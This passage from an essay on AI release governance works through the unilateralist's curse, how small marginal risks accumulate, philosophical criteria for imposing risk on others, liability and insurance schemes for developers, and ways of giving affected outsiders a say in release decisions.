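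A real company may be more careful than the formula predicts, but that depends on who happens to run it.

### Several developers and one mistake

Good intentions would not fully solve the problem if several companies could each make the same release. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why with a simple model.

Suppose several developers have each worked out how to build a model with a dangerous new ability. All want only what is best for the world, but each must estimate whether releasing the model would do more good than harm. The true value of a release is −1, so nobody should go ahead. The errors in their estimates are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A developer releases the model only if its estimate is positive, which means overestimating the value by more than 1.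 Each developer has about a 15.9% chance of doing so.

If N developers make independent estimates, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − 0.159)^N.

| Number of developers | Chance of a harmful release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

As the number of developers grows, the outcome gets worse because the most optimistic one decides for everybody, even though no developer becomes less careful. A developer that understands this should require more than a slightly positive estimate before releasing. In a version of the model where the value of the release also varies at random, the best rule is to act only on estimates above 0.54 when there are two developers and above 1 when there are four.

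Developers could also share their evidence, or agree to follow a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues ask who should vote. If two of three capable developers favor a release that will affect millions of people, and almost all of those people oppose it, a vote among the three seems to leave out the people with the most at stake. This vote may also be skewed, because a company that thought the technology too dangerous to develop would have no vote.

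The independence assumption makes the table too pessimistic in one respect. Frontier developers read one another's published results and hire from the same pool of researchers, so ten companies' errors overlap. But a vote won't reveal a blind spot they all share. Competition also makes the situation worse than the model suggests, because the model assumes that nobody gains by being first.

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If a release has a true value of +1 and five bodies must each consent to it, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is also 58%. Adding vetoes therefore makes dangerous releases less likely but also blocks more good ones, so it matters whether a new veto-holder brings new information.

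One objection to this caution is that much progress came from people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might not have improved the past. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with his access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue for the opposite conclusion. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential. Their argument is more persuasive for releases that nobody can undo, such as published weights, than for a maverick's bad theory, which scientists can abandon.

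### How twenty small risks add up

Many releases that each add little risk can together add a lot. Suppose the models already on the market create a 1% annual chance of catastrophe, and five developers each release four more over a year. If every release raises the existing chance by a tenth, the first takes it from 1% to 1.1%, and the twentieth takes it to 6.7%. Every developer can truthfully make the marginal risk argument that its model added little to the existing risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and warns that it could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology.

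A fixed limit on the total would prevent this. If the limit were 1.5%, the fifth release would exceed it. But the first four companies to finish would use up the whole allowance, perhaps on advertising models, and leave none for the hospitals. Somebody would have to divide the allowance among developers, and no developer has the authority to do that. Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve decisions that rest heavily on marginal risk. This rule makes one company examine the argument more closely, but it can't limit the risk the other four add.

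In another version of the argument, two companies sell models that are equally useful to criminals. If either company withdraws its model, the criminals will switch to the other one, so each company can correctly conclude that withdrawing alone would achieve nothing. But if both withdrew, the criminals would lose the help. The companies could agree to act together, although competition law might make them wary.

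Marginal risk still matters. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. Blocking that model would lose its benefits and barely improve safety. But the framework also notes that most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with what is already available, and that a comparison on release day doesn't establish how much harm may follow later. Outsiders also can't add up several companies' estimates when each company measures risk in its own way.

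### When may one person impose a risk on another?

Adding up harms and benefits does not show who gets which. If a release saves lives in one country and endangers people in another, the people endangered may have a fair complaint even if the benefits outweigh the harms overall. Philosophers have proposed several tests for when such a complaint should prevail.

A hypothetical release helps to compare them. The model will save 5,000 lives by speeding up medical research. It also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would kill a million people, or 100 expected deaths.

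On the simplest view, nobody may expose other people to a risk of serious harm without their consent. This would forbid releasing a frontier model, since nobody can ask eight billion people. It would also forbid driving to work, flying a plane over a town, or lighting a gas stove in an apartment building.

Defenders of consent can exempt very small risks. If the catastrophe were equally likely to strike anyone, the release would give each person a 1 in 80 million chance of dying from it, lower than many risks people routinely impose on one another. An exemption broad enough to allow driving would therefore probably allow the release too. But the exemption has the same problem as marginal risk arguments, because it would also allow the next thousand releases if each were judged separately.

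On a second view, a risk is acceptable if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. The release easily meets this test because it is expected to save 5,000 lives and cause 100 deaths. This view explains why driving is acceptable, and it takes into account the patients who will die if the company does nothing.

The view's answer depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. The release stops being worthwhile if the real chance is more than 1 in 200, so the answer would hold even if that chance were fifty times the estimate. But if the catastrophe could kill everyone alive, the probability would have to be below 1 in 1.6 million, and no existing test could establish that. The view also gives no weight to who benefits, so the release would be justified even if all 5,000 patients lived in rich countries and all the likely victims lived in poor ones.

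The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson tried to keep what is right in both views. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving meets this condition because drivers endanger one another about equally and nearly everyone gains from having roads. A factory that pollutes a village fails it if none of the villagers work at the factory or buy its products.

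Under Hansson's test, whether the release is acceptable depends on arrangements outside the model. A patient who can get the new medicines receives a benefit in exchange for bearing the risk. A farmer who can't afford them and has no influence over the developer bears only the risk. The company could improve its case by making the medicines cheap, compensating people it harms and giving outsiders a real say in its decisions. The test is harder to apply when someone has to decide what the "system" includes. A developer might argue that the farmer already gains from science as a whole, including vaccines that other people invented, but an argument that broad could excuse almost any technology.

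In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick asks whether a policy can be justified to every individual it affects, judged by that person's prospects beforehand. He imagines a million children who will all die of a virus without a vaccine. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full protection, but would otherwise fail. About a thousand children would die with the second vaccine. Frick thinks doctors may still choose it, because it offers each child the better prospect when nobody knows whom it will fail.

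If the medical benefits of the release were spread evenly, each person would have a 1 in 1.6 million chance of being saved and a 1 in 80 million chance of being killed, so the company could justify the release to everyone. If only the richest billion people could get the medicines, the other seven billion would face a small risk without benefiting and could reasonably object. Frick and Hansson both treat the distribution of benefits as decisive, though their arguments differ.

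Frick also limits how far people may rely on prospects. A society might improve everyone's life expectancy by drawing lots and forcing the losers into deadly medical experiments. Frick rejects this because the policy must be justifiable at each stage, including when officials seize the losers. A developer would face a similar problem if it learned after release that attackers were about to use its model against a particular city. It couldn't justify inaction to the city's residents by saying that the odds had looked good at launch, so it would need to keep the ability to intervene.

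Frick's test doesn't account for whether people would die separately or all at once. If a billion people each face a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, about a thousand will die. A single one-in-a-million chance of killing all billion gives each person the same risk and has the same expected number of deaths, yet many people would consider it much worse because it could destroy whole societies at once. Anyone who agrees needs a reason beyond fairness to each individual to limit the size of the worst outcome.

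### Making the developer pay

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. This puts the cost of residual risk on the developer that accepted it. Under negligence, the more common rule, the developer pays only if it was careless, so the victims bear the loss when a carefully released model still causes harm.

The judgment-proof problem complicates the case for strict liability, which otherwise seems plainly better for third parties. Suppose the company with $500 billion in assets could halve the chance of catastrophe, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, by buying a $600 million safeguard. Under strict liability, the safeguard reduces the company's expected payments from $1 billion to $500 million, so it isn't worth buying. Under negligence, a company with the safeguard pays nothing after a disaster, so buying it saves $1 billion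 in expected payments. The safeguard is worthwhile for society under either rule because it prevents $10 billion of expected harm. For this reason, Shavell found that negligence generally gives judgment-proof companies a stronger incentive to take care.

A negligence rule works only if a court can tell what proper care is, and nobody has settled that for frontier models. It also doesn't discourage a company from making a dangerous release if the company takes all the proper precautions. A legislature could make companies strictly liable for the harm they cause and separately penalize them for skipping required safeguards.

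Compulsory insurance would let victims collect more than the company owns and would make the company pay part of the cost when it releases the model. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. Without insurance, that person expects to pay $1,000. With compulsory cover of $500,000, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the $10,000 in expected harm.

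Insurance changes how careful people are. If insurers can observe precautions and reduce the premium for them, a company has a reason to invest in safety. If they can't, a fully insured company has less to lose and may take less care. Insurers learned to price fire insurance from records of many thousands of fires, but they have no such record of AI catastrophes, and a developer's safeguards may change from month to month.

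The harm is also too large to insure in full. Covering it in the example would take $10 trillion, but the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had less than $1 trillion of combined capital in 2025. If the law required $500 billion of cover on top of the company's own assets, the company's expected cost would rise to about $1 billion. It would still release the advertising model for a gain of $2 billion, and it would have even less reason to release the hospital model, which it already holds back. Shavell recognized this side effect and found that the best requirement may well be less than full cover.

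American nuclear law partly addresses the problem with a shared fund. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys private insurance, and all operators contribute if damages from one operator's accident exceed its coverage. Together, these provide about $16 billion. An equivalent for AI would give developers a financial reason to watch one another's safeguards. But the nuclear law caps what operators owe, so victims of a larger disaster would depend on Congress for the rest.

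In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one. The developer would then pay for a risk that nobody can insure while the company still exists and has money.

In the running example, the company's assets cover only $0.5 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm. Suppose the same weakness has a 5% chance of causing a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. Punitive damages of $190 billion after that accident would add $9.5 billion (5% of $190 billion) to the company's expected costs. Those costs would then equal the full expected harm, so the company wouldn't release the advertising model.

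Weil's proposal works only if warning accidents are reasonably common. If their probability were 1%, the damages would have to be $950 billion, more than the company has. If a catastrophe came without warning, there would be no earlier accident for a court to punish. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and each side would hire experts to dispute the estimate. The break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of event Weil has in mind, but the US Supreme Court has held since 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a court awarded $100 million in compensation for the break-in, punitive damages would normally stay below $1 billion. Developers would also have a strong reason to conceal small accidents, so the proposal needs effective reporting rules.

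### Giving outsiders a say

Money can compensate someone for a stolen password but not for their own death, so outsiders might prefer a role in the decision itself. NASA requires a spokesperson to consent on behalf of the people a mission endangers, and American rules for medical research require ethics committees to include a member from outside the institution and one who isn't a scientist. A developer could give public representatives seats on the committee that reviews its releases.

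A representative of the people who bear the risk could ask questions that insiders overlook. Before the ExploitGym test, a representative of companies that run online services might have asked what would happen to those companies if the isolation failed. But one member of a committee of nine has little influence without a veto, and a representative who doesn't understand the tests could use a veto to block useful models for bad reasons. Representatives would also need access to secrets, independent technical advice and protection from dismissal. If the developer chooses the representatives, it can choose people who agree with it.

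It is also hard to decide whom a representative of third parties should speak for. Hospitals that fear cyberattacks and patients waiting for new medicines are both third parties, and they might want opposite decisions. Medical volunteers can refuse to take part even after the ethics committee has approved an experiment. Someone who lives near a hospital that attackers might target has no such choice, so a representative's approval is much weaker consent.

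An elected government could instead set a risk limit that every developer must respect, as regulators do for aircraft. This limit could cover the combined risk from all developers, which no company's own framework can do. It would also let people debate the limit before a disaster.

Surveys suggest that Americans would accept slower progress in return for rules. When Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 American adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. This result is more informative than one showing only that people want AI to be safe, because respondents had to weigh safety against speed. But the question didn't specify the size of the risk or the length of the delay. A government could use the result to justify having a risk limit, but not to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

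Legislators would also have to write a limit that engineers can check. Common capability tiers would be easier to check than a probability of catastrophe and would also suit the European code, but they would control the risk less directly.

An election also gives a vote only to the citizens of one country. If the United States set the limit for American developers, people in Kenya or Brazil would face the remaining risk without having voted for anyone involved. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. An international agreement could give other countries a say, but their governments would have to persuade the few countries that host frontier developers to accept limits on their own companies.
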